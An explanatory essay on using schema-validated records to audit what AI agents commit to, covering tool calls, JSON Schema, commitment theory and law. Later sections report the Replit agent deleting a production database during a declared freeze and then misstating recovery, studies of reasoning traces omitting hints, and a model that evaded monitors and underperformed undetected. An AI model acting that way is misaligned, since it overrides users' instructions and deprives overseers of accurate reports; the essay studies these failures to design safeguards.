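# Schema-Validated Records for Auditing What AI Agents Commit To

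## AI agents, tool calls and schemas

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools, with some freedom over which tools it calls and when. Companies now let agents issue refunds, buy goods, change databases and send messages. When one of those actions goes wrong, somebody has to work out what the agent did and who allowed it. The commitment record is one way to make this possible. The agent may reason in ordinary prose, but any output that binds a person or organisation, or requests a change outside the conversation, must be a small structured object. Before the action goes ahead, ordinary software checks the object against a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values it must have. The operator then stores the object so others can examine it later.

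In an invented example, a customer buys a lamp and a kettle from an online shop for €48.00 each, returns the kettle, and asks the shop's support agent for a refund. The prices are the same so that you can't tell from the amount which item a €48.00 payment was for.

### One pass through the loop

Before the model reads the customer's message, the shop's software attaches a list of available tools. This list has two: `lookup_order`, which reads an order, and `issue_refund`, which pays money back. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, also includes refunds in its opening list of things a tool might do. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model does not receive the code behind the tool. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude, Anthropic's model, receives only the schema and, after a call, the result.

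Suppose the agent has already called `lookup_order`, and the answer shows that the warehouse has the kettle back. The next pass goes like this:

1. The shop's software sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the order data, together with the list of tools.
2. The model produces some free text about what to do: two items on the order, one of them back in the warehouse, price €48.00. This text is the reasoning trace.
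3. The model produces a tool call, which consists of a function name (`issue_refund`) and a set of arguments, and stops.
4. The shop's software picks the name and arguments out of the response and runs its own refund code, which instructs the payment company.
5. The software adds the outcome to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either makes another call or writes the reply that the customer reads.

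OpenAI and Anthropic document the same tool-calling cycle under slightly different names. Anthropic's version is a while loop that runs as long as the model's response ends in a tool request.

Money moves only in step 4, which the shop's software carries out. The language model produces only text, including the tool call. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The software determines whether a tool call is carried out, so the shop can add any check it wants between steps 3 and 4. If the software runs every call unchecked, then for practical purposes the model is acting whenever it writes a tool call.

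Developers do not always control what happens between a tool request and its execution. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the search has usually finished by the time the developer's software receives the response. The shop runs its own refund code, so it controls whether a requested refund is paid. Its code has to handle multiple requests, because a single response can contain several calls or none, and OpenAI advises developers to assume several.

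### The same decision as a sentence and as an object

At the end of the pass, the customer reads something like "I've refunded your kettle." If that sentence were the only record of the decision, a program could search it for the word "refunded" but could not extract the amount, the currency or the order, because the sentence contains none of them. It also could not determine whether any refund took place, because a model can write that sentence without calling the tool.

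The tool call carries the same decision in this form:

```json
{
  "order_id": "1042",
  "item": "kettle",
  "amount_cents": 4800,
  "currency": "EUR"
}
```

This is JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a common text format for exchanging data. Each line pairs a name with a value, and the curly brackets group the pairs into one object. The amount is in cents because whole numbers avoid rounding problems. A program can now check whether an amount is present, whether it is a number above zero, and whether the shop pays out in that currency. With access to the shop's database, it can also compare the order number and price with the order itself.

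Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a developer who is writing a regex (a text-search pattern) to extract a decision from a model's prose should have made that decision a tool call. OpenAI also advises against making the model fill in anything the software already knows. For example, if the customer picked the order from a menu, code should supply the order number, and the refund tool should not ask the model for it. This gives the model one less field to get wrong, but the record that the shop stores should still contain the number.

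### What a schema can require

JSON Schema is the usual language for writing such requirements down. Wright and Andrews (2026), in *JSON Schema*, describe it as a format that asserts "what a JSON document must look like". A schema is itself a piece of JSON. One for the refund could read:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id":     { "type": "string" },
    "item":         { "type": "string" },
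    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
    "currency":     { "enum": ["EUR", "GBP"] }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "item", "amount_cents", "currency"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword `type` restricts what kind of value is allowed. JSON Schema (2020), the specification of the validation keywords, has six basic types (null, boolean, object, array, number and string) plus `integer`, which matches any number with a zero fractional part. With `type` set to `integer`, 4800 and 4800.0 pass, but 4800.5 fails. `"4800"` also fails, because the quotation marks make it a string.

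`enum` lists the only values the field may take, so "euros" is not valid in place of "EUR". `minimum` sets the lowest allowed value, here one cent. JSON Schema's official tutorial, *Get started*, similarly limits a product's price by setting the related keyword `exclusiveMinimum` to zero.

The last two lines are easy to get wrong. A field described under `properties` is optional unless it is also listed under `required`. A schema also allows unknown fields unless `additionalProperties` is false. Without that line, a model could add `"approved_by": "manager"` to the refund, and the record would still pass with an unchecked claim of approval.

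A validator is ordinary, deterministic code that checks a record against the schema and accepts or rejects it before it takes effect. It returns at least true or false. *JSON Schema*, the core specification (Wright, 2020), also provides for fuller output that includes the location of the relevant keyword. The shop's software can use this output to identify that the record failed at `minimum` under `amount_cents`, and can pass the error back to the model for another try.

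| Change to the kettle record | Validator's answer |
|---|---|
| `amount_cents` is `"4800"` | Rejected at `type` |
| `amount_cents` is 0 | Rejected at `minimum` |
| `currency` is "euros" | Rejected at `enum` |
| No `item` field | Rejected at `required` |
| Extra field `approved_by` | Rejected at `additionalProperties` |
| `currency` is "GBP" | Accepted |
| `amount_cents` is 48 | Accepted |
| `item` is "lamp" | Accepted |

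A shop would care far more about the mistakes the validator accepts than about a stray pair of quotation marks, because it would pay out in the wrong currency, send 48 cents instead of €48.00, or refund a lamp that the customer still has. Records with these mistakes are schema-valid, meaning that they conform to the schema. The validator has only the record and the schema, and neither contains the warehouse's entry for the kettle. Catching these errors takes further checks against the shop's own data.

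A record can match its schema and still be wrong. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in five business tasks with invented documents. In the task closest to filling in a refund, the model had to extract typed fields from invoices and complaints. The automatic scorer flagged 642 of the 1,194 outputs that passed the schema, or about 54%, because their field accuracy fell below 0.99. On report summaries, it flagged 9 of 737.

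I would not carry the 54% over to a live refund desk, so to speak, and neither would the study's own design allow it.

The threshold is strict enough that one wrong field can trigger a flag, and Shapiro and colleagues treat the flags as candidates for review because no human had yet confirmed them as errors. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small model well behind those on sale today. A better model would lower the rate, but the validator still could not tell a correct €48.00 from an incorrect one.

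### Where the practice comes from

Schemas and logs predate language models. Programmers have long written typed interfaces, in which a function declares what arguments it takes and the compiler or server rejects anything else. Banks send each other payment instructions as messages with set fields for the account, amount and currency. Many databases write each change to a log before applying it, so that after a crash the log shows which changes had gone through.

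Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly*, a republished article on agents that move money or alter critical records, describes two more precursors. One is Carl Hewitt's 1973 Actor model, in which programs share no state and communicate only by messages. The other is role-based access control, which ties permissions to a person's role. The article recommends treating an agent's output as an untrusted claim that it wants something done, and letting the software that receives the claim decide whether to do it.

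JSON Schema began with proposals by Kris Zyp in 2007, according to Naftiko's *JSON Schema*, and its current release dates from December 2020. Work on a formal standard continues at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a July draft, warns implementers not to adopt it yet in place of the widely used versions.

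OpenAI introduced function calling in June 2023, according to the online tutorial *Function Calling Mechanism Explained*. Developers could describe a function and get back a structured request, but the arguments weren't guaranteed to fit the schema. JSON mode then solved part of the problem. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* says it ensures valid JSON but no particular schema, so `{"refund": "yes"}` would have been acceptable output.

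OpenAI began guaranteeing that a model's output would match a schema in August 2024, with Structured Outputs. Its strict setting constrains the model's text during generation. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* gives the example of a maths problem whose solution must be a list of steps and a final answer. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* noted three restrictions at launch: only a subset of JSON Schema was supported, every object had to set `additionalProperties` to false, and no field could be optional. OpenAI still imposes all three, although a field that allows null can stand in for an optional one.

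Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* announced a public beta for two models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. The November 2025 edition of Anthropic's documentation, *Structured outputs*, illustrated the benefit of strict mode with a booking system that needs the number of passengers. Strict mode ensures that the system gets the number 2, where Claude might otherwise supply the word "two" or the text string "2". The current edition lists 17 models and has dropped the beta label. It distinguishes a fixed format for the model's reply from a strict mode for its tool calls, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers both. The kettle refund needs strict mode because the shop's software acts on the tool call.

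According to the providers' current documentation, strictness is a setting that is not always on by default. OpenAI recommends it for every function, but requests through its Chat Completions interface don't use it unless the developer turns it on. The providers also support different parts of JSON Schema. OpenAI supports `minimum` except on fine-tuned models, while Anthropic rejects a schema that contains it. A shop using Claude would therefore have to leave the one-cent minimum out of the schema it sends and check the amount in its own validator.

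### What an audit adds

An audit is a check by someone who did not see the action happen and does not have to trust the operator. Six months after the refund, an accountant might ask why €48.00 left the shop's account. If the shop has kept only the chat, she has one sentence about a kettle and must trust the shop for the rest. With stored records, she can look up order 1042, see which item the agent named, and check whether the refunds on that order total more than the customer paid. She can also compare the figures with the payment company's statement, which is independent of the shop.

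The records still sit on the shop's own machines, where an employee could edit them. Stack Overflow suggests cryptographic signatures as one remedy, since they would let an outsider verify a decision without relying on editable text logs. But signatures protect only what the shop stores, so the choice of what to store matters as much. Shapiro and colleagues recommend logging the provider's output, the schema validation result and the reviewer's decision as three separate events. If the shop keeps only the refunds that went through, the accountant will never learn that the agent first tried to refund the lamp and that a check stopped it.

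## What counts as a commitment by an AI agent

A commitment is an output that binds a person or organisation, or requests a change outside the conversation. The shop's agent makes one when it writes "We'll refund €48.00 for the kettle" to the customer, which obliges the shop to pay, or when it calls `issue_refund` to request that the shop's software move money. Most of an agent's outputs are not commitments, though some come close.

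| | In the kettle case | Is it a commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | The reasoning trace contains "kettle is back, so €48.00 is due" | No. The customer never receives it and no software acts on it. |
| Prediction | "Refunds usually arrive within five days" | No. The shop doesn't undertake to make it come true. |
| Draft | The agent fills in the refund's four fields in a note and submits nothing | No. Any field can still change. |
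| Proposal | "Shall I refund €48.00 to your card?" | No. The agent must produce something more before money can move. |
| Commitment | The agent calls `issue_refund` for 4800 cents on order 1042 | Yes. |
| Executed action | The shop's code instructs the payment company | No. The software does this in response to the commitment. |
| Outcome | €48.00 reaches the customer, or her bank rejects it because she closed the account | No. It is a fact about the world. |

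The line between a proposal and a commitment is the hardest to draw, because a shop may hold every refund until a manager approves it. A held tool call is a commitment that hasn't taken effect yet, because the agent has nothing left to do. The validator, the manager and the payment code handle the rest. The question to the customer also needs a yes, but it is a proposal, because the agent must still produce another output with an exact amount before any money can move.

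Commitments and executed actions don't always match one to one. A validator can reject a refund, which leaves a commitment with no action. A bug can run the same call twice, so one commitment produces two payments.

### Singh's social commitments

Researchers in multi-agent systems were treating promises as data structures long before language models could write them. The field studies programs that deal with one another, often on behalf of different owners. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, developed the account of commitments that many of these researchers use. His *Commitments in multiagent systems* distinguishes a psychological commitment, which is an agent's attachment to its own plan or belief, from a social commitment, which one party owes to another. An agent that has decided to refund a customer for a kettle has only a psychological commitment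 until it tells someone.

A social commitment has four parts, which *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) writes as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. Suppose the agent wrote, before the customer posted the kettle, that the shop would refund her once it arrived:

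```
C(SHOP, CUSTOMER, kettle back in warehouse, €48.00 paid to customer)
```

Singh adds an organisational context, which is the organisation whose rules back the promise. His example is eBay, which might penalise a seller who doesn't ship. Commitments are conditional by default, and an unconditional one has an antecedent that is already true.

The parties can then do things to the commitment, and events can change its state:

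| Step | What brings it about | In the kettle case |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The debtor makes it | The agent sends the promise on the shop's behalf |
| Detached | The antecedent becomes true | The warehouse logs the kettle |
| Discharged | The consequent becomes true | The customer receives €48.00 |
| Cancelled | The debtor withdraws it | The shop takes back the promise |
| Released | The creditor lets the debtor off | The customer tells the shop to forget the refund |
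| Delegated | The debtor passes it to a new debtor | The kettle's manufacturer takes over the refund |
| Assigned | The creditor passes it to a new creditor | The customer has the money sent to her sister |
| Violated | It detaches and the debtor fails to discharge it | The kettle is back and the shop never pays |

Detachment and discharge can happen in either order, so the shop may pay before the kettle arrives. Cancelling is more restricted than it appears in the table. Under Singh's test, a debtor complies only if it discharges every detached commitment, so a shop that cancels after the kettle comes back has not complied.

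Some newer designs are stricter about when a commitment begins and ends. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a nine-status life cycle in which a request only records a proposal, and the commitment becomes binding once the other side accepts that same version of it. A report that the work is finished doesn't discharge the commitment until the party that delegated the work has verified the evidence. In the refund example, a "success" message from the payment code would be evidence of payment, but the commitment would stay open until someone had checked that the money arrived.

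The `issue_refund` call fits Singh's notation less neatly. The shop already owes the €48.00, so the agent is requesting payment of an existing debt rather than creating a new one. A definition of commitment for auditing still has to cover the call, because an accountant who wants to know why money left the account will start from the payment.

Singh's *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* separates practical commitments, which oblige a party to bring something about, from dialectical ones, in which a party takes a position on whether something is true. An agent that says "I will refund your kettle" makes a practical commitment, which the shop discharges by paying. If the agent instead says "I've refunded your kettle", the commitment is dialectical. If no refund had been made at that point, the shop has made a false claim, and paying later doesn't change that.

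### Who may release a promise

The rule that the creditor releases and the debtor cancels becomes important when several people talk to the same agent. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested six language models on this rule in scripted workplace chats. A colleague asked the agent to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room when the agenda was final. The agent promised in the same words every time, and later somebody called the task off. Only the colleague, someone the colleague had named, or someone the operator's policy authorised had the standing to do that, so a manager could not do it by rank alone.

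Without a written policy on who may cancel a promise, gpt-6.1-sol, the most accurate of the six models, dropped its promise in 83% of runs after an unauthorised peer directly cancelled it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, tended to make the opposite mistake. When the colleague who was owed the promise cancelled it, the model acknowledged the cancellation but, in 69% of runs, did the task anyway a few turns later. Adding a one-paragraph policy mostly corrected gpt-6.1-sol's mistake, but it helped Qwen3.5-9B little and made gpt-6-luna more likely to carry out promises it had been released from (49% of runs, up from 21%).

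A record of the promise's current state helped with that error. When Wei and colleagues had the agents keep a ledger of their own commitments, four of the five models tested stopped carrying out released promises. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, against 49% with the policy alone. The tests were scripted chats about rooms and reports, with no money at stake. The models also kept the ledger themselves, so the result doesn't show how well a ledger kept by ordinary software would work. It suggests that an agent needs more than the chat history to track which promises it still has to keep.

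### Why promises can be audited and intentions can't

Earlier languages for communication between agents, such as KQML and FIPA ACL, defined a message by the mental state behind it. On that view, "I'll refund you" means that the sender intends to pay, so anyone checking the message must find out whether the sender had that intention. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) points out that this requires knowledge of the agent's inner workings, which an observer often can't get. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, raised the same objection for systems whose agents come from different builders, because there is no uniform method for determining what they all believe and intend.

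If a message creates a commitment, an observer who saw the message can check whether the sender kept it without examining the sender's internal workings. For example, if a shop promises to pay €48.00 when a kettle is returned, the observer can check whether the kettle came back and whether the shop paid.

Singh illustrates the difference between a commitment and a goal with an airline that sells 120 tickets for a 100-seat plane. The airline owes each of the 120 passengers a seat, but it can't have the goal of seating them all, and it expects some not to turn up. An auditor can count the 120 commitments and check how many the airline kept, which is simpler than establishing what it intended, because that depends on statistics about no-shows.

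An observer who can read an agent's messages must also know what each message counts as, which depends on convention. For example, a broker's price quote for a share reports the last known trade, while a shop's price quote can be an offer to sell. A tool such as `issue_refund` removes much of this ambiguity because the shop's code defines what a call to it does.

The parties may also disagree about a commitment's status. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, treat this as a basic difficulty for systems whose members send messages at different times and observe different events. If the customer writes "keep the money" just as the shop pays, she may think she released the shop from its debt, while the shop thinks it discharged the debt by paying. Only one party's log would not show the disagreement.

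### Who the law holds to an agent's words

Singh's notation includes a debtor but doesn't specify who that is when software writes the promise. Wei and colleagues name the agent itself as the debtor, which works for a test in a chat channel. But an agent has no money of its own, and a customer who is owed €48.00 needs a debtor who can pay.

In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided whether an airline was liable for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada didn't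 give him the reduced fare. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for all the information on its site and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

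Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care but hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on its answer. Rivers didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract. In Singh's terms, its answer was closer to a dialectical commitment, a claim about the airline's policy, but the airline still had to pay damages. Most of the evidence came from Moffatt, who had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's words. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing the relevant part, so the ruling doesn't settle whether those terms could have protected it. It also doesn't settle whether a chatbot's outright promise would have bound the airline in contract.

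I̶t̶'s easy to make too much of the case.

In a message to a mailing list of lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described the ruling as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

US statutes already cover contracts made by software. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model text for states to enact. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to records without review by an individual.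 Such an agent can form a contract with a person or another electronic agent, even if no individual knew of the terms. The drafters explain in their comments that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine, and that the machine's acts are the acts of the person using it.

The drafters assumed that the machine was a tool working within preset programming. In 1999 they also foresaw that AI might produce agents able to act autonomously, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

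Under the Act, a customer who makes a mistake while dealing with a shop's electronic agent can escape its effect if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must also notify the shop promptly, take reasonable steps to return or destroy what she received, and have had no benefit from it. The comments suggest a confirmation screen as one way to let customers prevent or correct mistakes. This protection doesn't apply if the agent makes the error, for example by refunding €480.00 for the kettle. The result then depends on the two sides' contract and the general law of mistake, unless they had agreed on an error-checking procedure that one of them failed to follow.

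The UN Commission on International Trade Law went further on machine errors in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone does not change this. However, an optional article limits when the other party can rely on an unexpected action. If the shop could not reasonably have expected its agent to offer €4,800.00 for a €48.00 kettle, and the customer knew or should have known this, she can't rely on the offer.

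The Model Law also covers systems whose output can vary for the same input, as a language model's can. UNCITRAL chose the word "action" over "decision", and avoided "autonomous", to avoid implying that such systems have a will of their own. Under another article, a contract is not invalid merely because its terms are in computer code. However, the Model Law has force only where a state enacts it. Other law governs consumer protection and the legal consequences of attributing an action.

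### Hard cases

A promise made only in chat is a commitment, because the agent binds the shop by writing it. Schemas handle this case worst. If the agent writes "We'll refund you €48.00" without calling a tool, the validator has nothing to check and the shop's only record is the transcript. The shop can add a tool for recording promises and instruct the agent to make promises only through it, but a language model can still write one in chat. Detecting it would require software that analyzes prose, and the results would be uncertain.

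A read-only query can do harm even though it leaves the database unchanged. If `lookup_order` returns a stranger's address and the agent passes it on, someone outside the shop now has information that the shop can't take back. The drafters at the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws faced a similar problem with mistaken purchases, because a buyer who returns information has already benefited from having access to it. In *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith define a maintenance commitment as one to keep a state true. An example is a commitment to keep a customer's address known only to her and the shop. The query can break that commitment without creating a new one. A request that sends data to someone new should therefore count as a request for change, even if the tool is described as "read".

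Some agents have a tool that runs shell commands, and its schema may have only one text field, `command`. A command that lists files and a command that deletes the order database are both strings, so both are schema-valid. The second is plainly a commitment, but the record has no field for its effect that a simple validator can check. The shop could replace the shell with narrow tools such as `issue_refund`, or treat every shell command as a commitment because any of them might be one.

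A mouse click carries even less information. An agent that operates a website through the screen may output only "click" and a pair of coordinates, and the button at those coordinates may be "Cancel" on one page and "Confirm refund" on the next. The comments to the US Act give the example of a person who clicks "I agree" on a website. The click binds her because she could see the conditions, was free to refuse and knew what the click would do. A visitor who gains access without identifying herself or agreeing to anything may have no legal relationship with the site. Because a click's meaning depends on the page, a useful record has to include what the page showed at that moment.

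Several small actions can also add up to a commitment that none of them contains. An agent might settle a price in one email, a quantity in the next and a delivery date in a third. Or, if the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above €5.00, an agent could refund the kettle in twelve payments of €4.00 without triggering that requirement. The US Act covers such cases by defining a transaction as "an action or set of actions". A validator that checks one record at a time would miss them, so the shop also needs a running total for each order.

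### Effect, reversibility or who is bound

Drawing the boundary by effect is practical because software can often enforce it. The shop knows which of its tools write to a database, send a message or move money, and it can require a record for every call to them without interpreting any prose. This boundary also covers harmful actions that create no obligation to anyone, such as deleting the shop's own sales figures. It works less well for promises made in chat, because they change no system the shop controls.

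The case for reversibility is that checks take time, managers who approve hundreds of trivial requests stop reading them, and the worst errors are the ones that nobody can undo. But whether an action is reversible often depends on someone else. The shop can ask for a mistaken refund back, though the customer may already have spent it. A reversible action can also be binding, as when a shop places a stock order that it can cancel only for a fee.

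Asking who is bound comes closest to what courts and creditors care about. It counts the chat promise as a commitment and excludes temporary files that matter to nobody. But software can't reliably compute the answer, and people may have to wait for it. Moffatt read the chatbot's reply in November 2022, and the tribunal didn't decide whether the airline was liable for it until February 2024.

Counting an action as a commitment if it meets either the test of effect or the test of who is bound covers the main gap in each, but it also means recording some actions that turn out not to matter. Reversibility is better suited to deciding how strict the check should be. The shop could let its agent add a note to an order immediately but hold a €480.00 refund for a manager to review, and keep a record of both.

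## Why reasoning and commitments are kept apart

The argument for keeping an agent's reasoning apart from its commitments has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone has to interpret free text before checking it.
2. A check that can stop an action needs an unambiguous object to examine before the action happens.
3. A model's account of itself is unreliable evidence of what it did or why.
4. So whatever takes effect should be a separate typed object, with a declared type for each field.

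The first two premises would apply even to an agent that never misreported anything. The third is the most disputed, and most of the evidence concerns it.

### Checking prose means interpreting it

Interpreting free text to find an agent's decision adds errors. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker in a simulator and compared each action with the decision the model had just stated. When Wang read the decision from an explicit tag, it differed from the action in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a parser extracted the decision from free text, the apparent mismatch rate was 22–26%. Wang attributes most of the increase to the parser misreading the models' decisions.

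A second language model could read the reasoning, since models handle prose far better than a text search does. This would probably work for a plain fact, such as whether a sentence mentions €48.00, but it works less well when the reading requires judgement. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used two automated methods to check the same 10,276 reasoning traces for acknowledgement of a planted hint that had changed a model's answer. A text search backed by a panel of three models found an acknowledgement in 82.6% of the traces, while Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 69.7%. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the figures were 97.3% and 53.9%.

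Part of that gap arises because the text search counted any mention of the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the answer depended on it. Both are reasonable ways to read a trace, so an operator who relies on prose has to choose who or what reads it, as well as which rule to apply.

Even with a schema, the agent has to interpret a message like "the kettle went back last week, where's my money?" to fill in the four fields, and it may fill them in wrongly. But it does this only once, before any money moves, and afterwards the validator, the payment code and the accountant all use the same recorded amount, 4800.

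### A check needs something to stop

In many companies' systems, an agent decides and acts in one continuous process. Varun Raj, an engineering executive, argues in TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution* that this leaves no point at which anyone can inspect a decision before the agent acts on it. People can use logs to find out what happened, but often too late to prevent the damage. Raj proposes that the system produce an explicit decision that other software must approve before acting on it. He offers no measurements, but his point about timing doesn't depend on any.

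A monitor that reads the agent's trace could also halt the agent without a schema. OpenAI already monitors its agents' full activity inside the company, including their reasoning. Such monitoring can catch suspicious plans that no field would reveal, so a shop might well want it, but it can't replace a check on the call itself. If a monitor approves the sentence "I'll refund the kettle" and the agent then calls `issue_refund` for the lamp, the monitor has approved a refund that never happened. The check has to examine the same object that the payment code will use.

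The rule also has to be in code. Stack Overflow compares a prompt telling an agent not to exceed $10,000 per trade with a numeric limit that software enforces. A model can reinterpret the prompt, and an attacker can override it with instructions hidden in a document, but neither action changes the limit that the software checks the order against.

### What the Replit agent told its user

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to SaaStr, he gave eleven warnings in capitals, and Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The agent still deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

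When Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, it replied that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty, according to screenshots described in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. It also told him that he couldn't roll the database back and that no automatic backups existed. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), an archived news report, quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July, which said that the rollback worked after the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database.

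Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, said that a rollback reverses database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent may simply have stated a plausible guess as fact.

The agent had claimed that it deleted the database, that it did so because it panicked, and that the data were gone for good. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion (Fortune, 2025). The rollback disproved the claim that the data were gone for good. The claim about panic remains untested, because the model produced it afterwards in answer to a question and no other evidence bears on it. Lemkin couldn't have told which of these claims were true by reading them more closely. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent.

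This is one incident, and most of the evidence comes from an angry customer's posts and screenshots. Lemkin also told his followers that the app was a demo, although the deleted data were real. Replit has since given the agent its documentation, which would probably have prevented the false statement about recovery.

A typed record alone wouldn't have saved the database. The text of the command doesn't mention deletion, and Replit then used one database for preview, testing and production, so a field naming the environment wouldn't have distinguished between them. A rule in code that blocked every database command during the freeze would have stopped this one. A list of stored checkpoints would have shown whether the data could be recovered, without anyone asking the agent.

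### What reasoning traces leave out

A reasoning trace should be better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes the trace before it answers or acts. Researchers test traces by planting a hint in a question, checking whether the hint changes the model's answer, and then looking for the hint in the trace. A trace is faithful, in this sense, if it acknowledges what influenced the answer.

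The best-known version is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025), which put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation did not indicate a complete one. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

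Young repeated the design with 12 newer or comparable open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential when the model switched to the hinted answer. With Sonnet as the judge, the models acknowledged 69.7% of influential hints overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't reliably more faithful.

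The kind of hint mattered too:

| What the hint claimed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

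The first row matters to a shop because a customer who writes "your agent already agreed to this refund last week" is applying much the same pressure as the hint that the models acknowledged least. However, exam questions differ greatly from refund requests, and Young didn't test agents with tools.

Chen and colleagues' figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%, while Young's was 74.8%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. Because the two studies differ by 36 points on nominally the same model, the rise from 25% or 39% to 69.7% should not be read as progress, and neither study's figure will transfer to a different system.

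Storing only the customer's chat would lose much of what the traces contain. Young's keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this difference suppression, which may be too strong, since the prompt asked the models to select an answer and didn't ask what had influenced them. The keyword counts are also approximate.

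Other work questions whether the reasons in the trace come before the choice they explain. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint, and they were as accurate as a language model that read the finished trace. This doesn't prove that the model had already decided, but it fits the suspicion that some reasoning justifies a choice already under way. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) raises the same concern about agents, whose stated reasons for using a tool may be plausible without having determined what they did.

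Even an accurate trace can mislead a reviewer about what the model will do next. *Mind the GAP* (2026) defines a warning signal for cases in which a model's trace explicitly mentions a risk but the model makes the forbidden tool call anyway. In Wang's poker experiment, the models reliably carried out the decisions they stated, but those decisions didn't always follow from the reasoning before them. A stated decision there was therefore better evidence of what the model would do than the reasoning was of its reasons.

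Defenders of traces reply that a monitor doesn't need a full account of the model's computation if the trace reveals misconduct often enough. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this case in a 2025 post that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites. The hint experiments don't refute this argument, because leaving a professor's opinion out of a trace is much easier than carrying out lengthy sabotage without ever writing about it.

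OpenAI's newest evidence weakens that defence somewhat. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning trace and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

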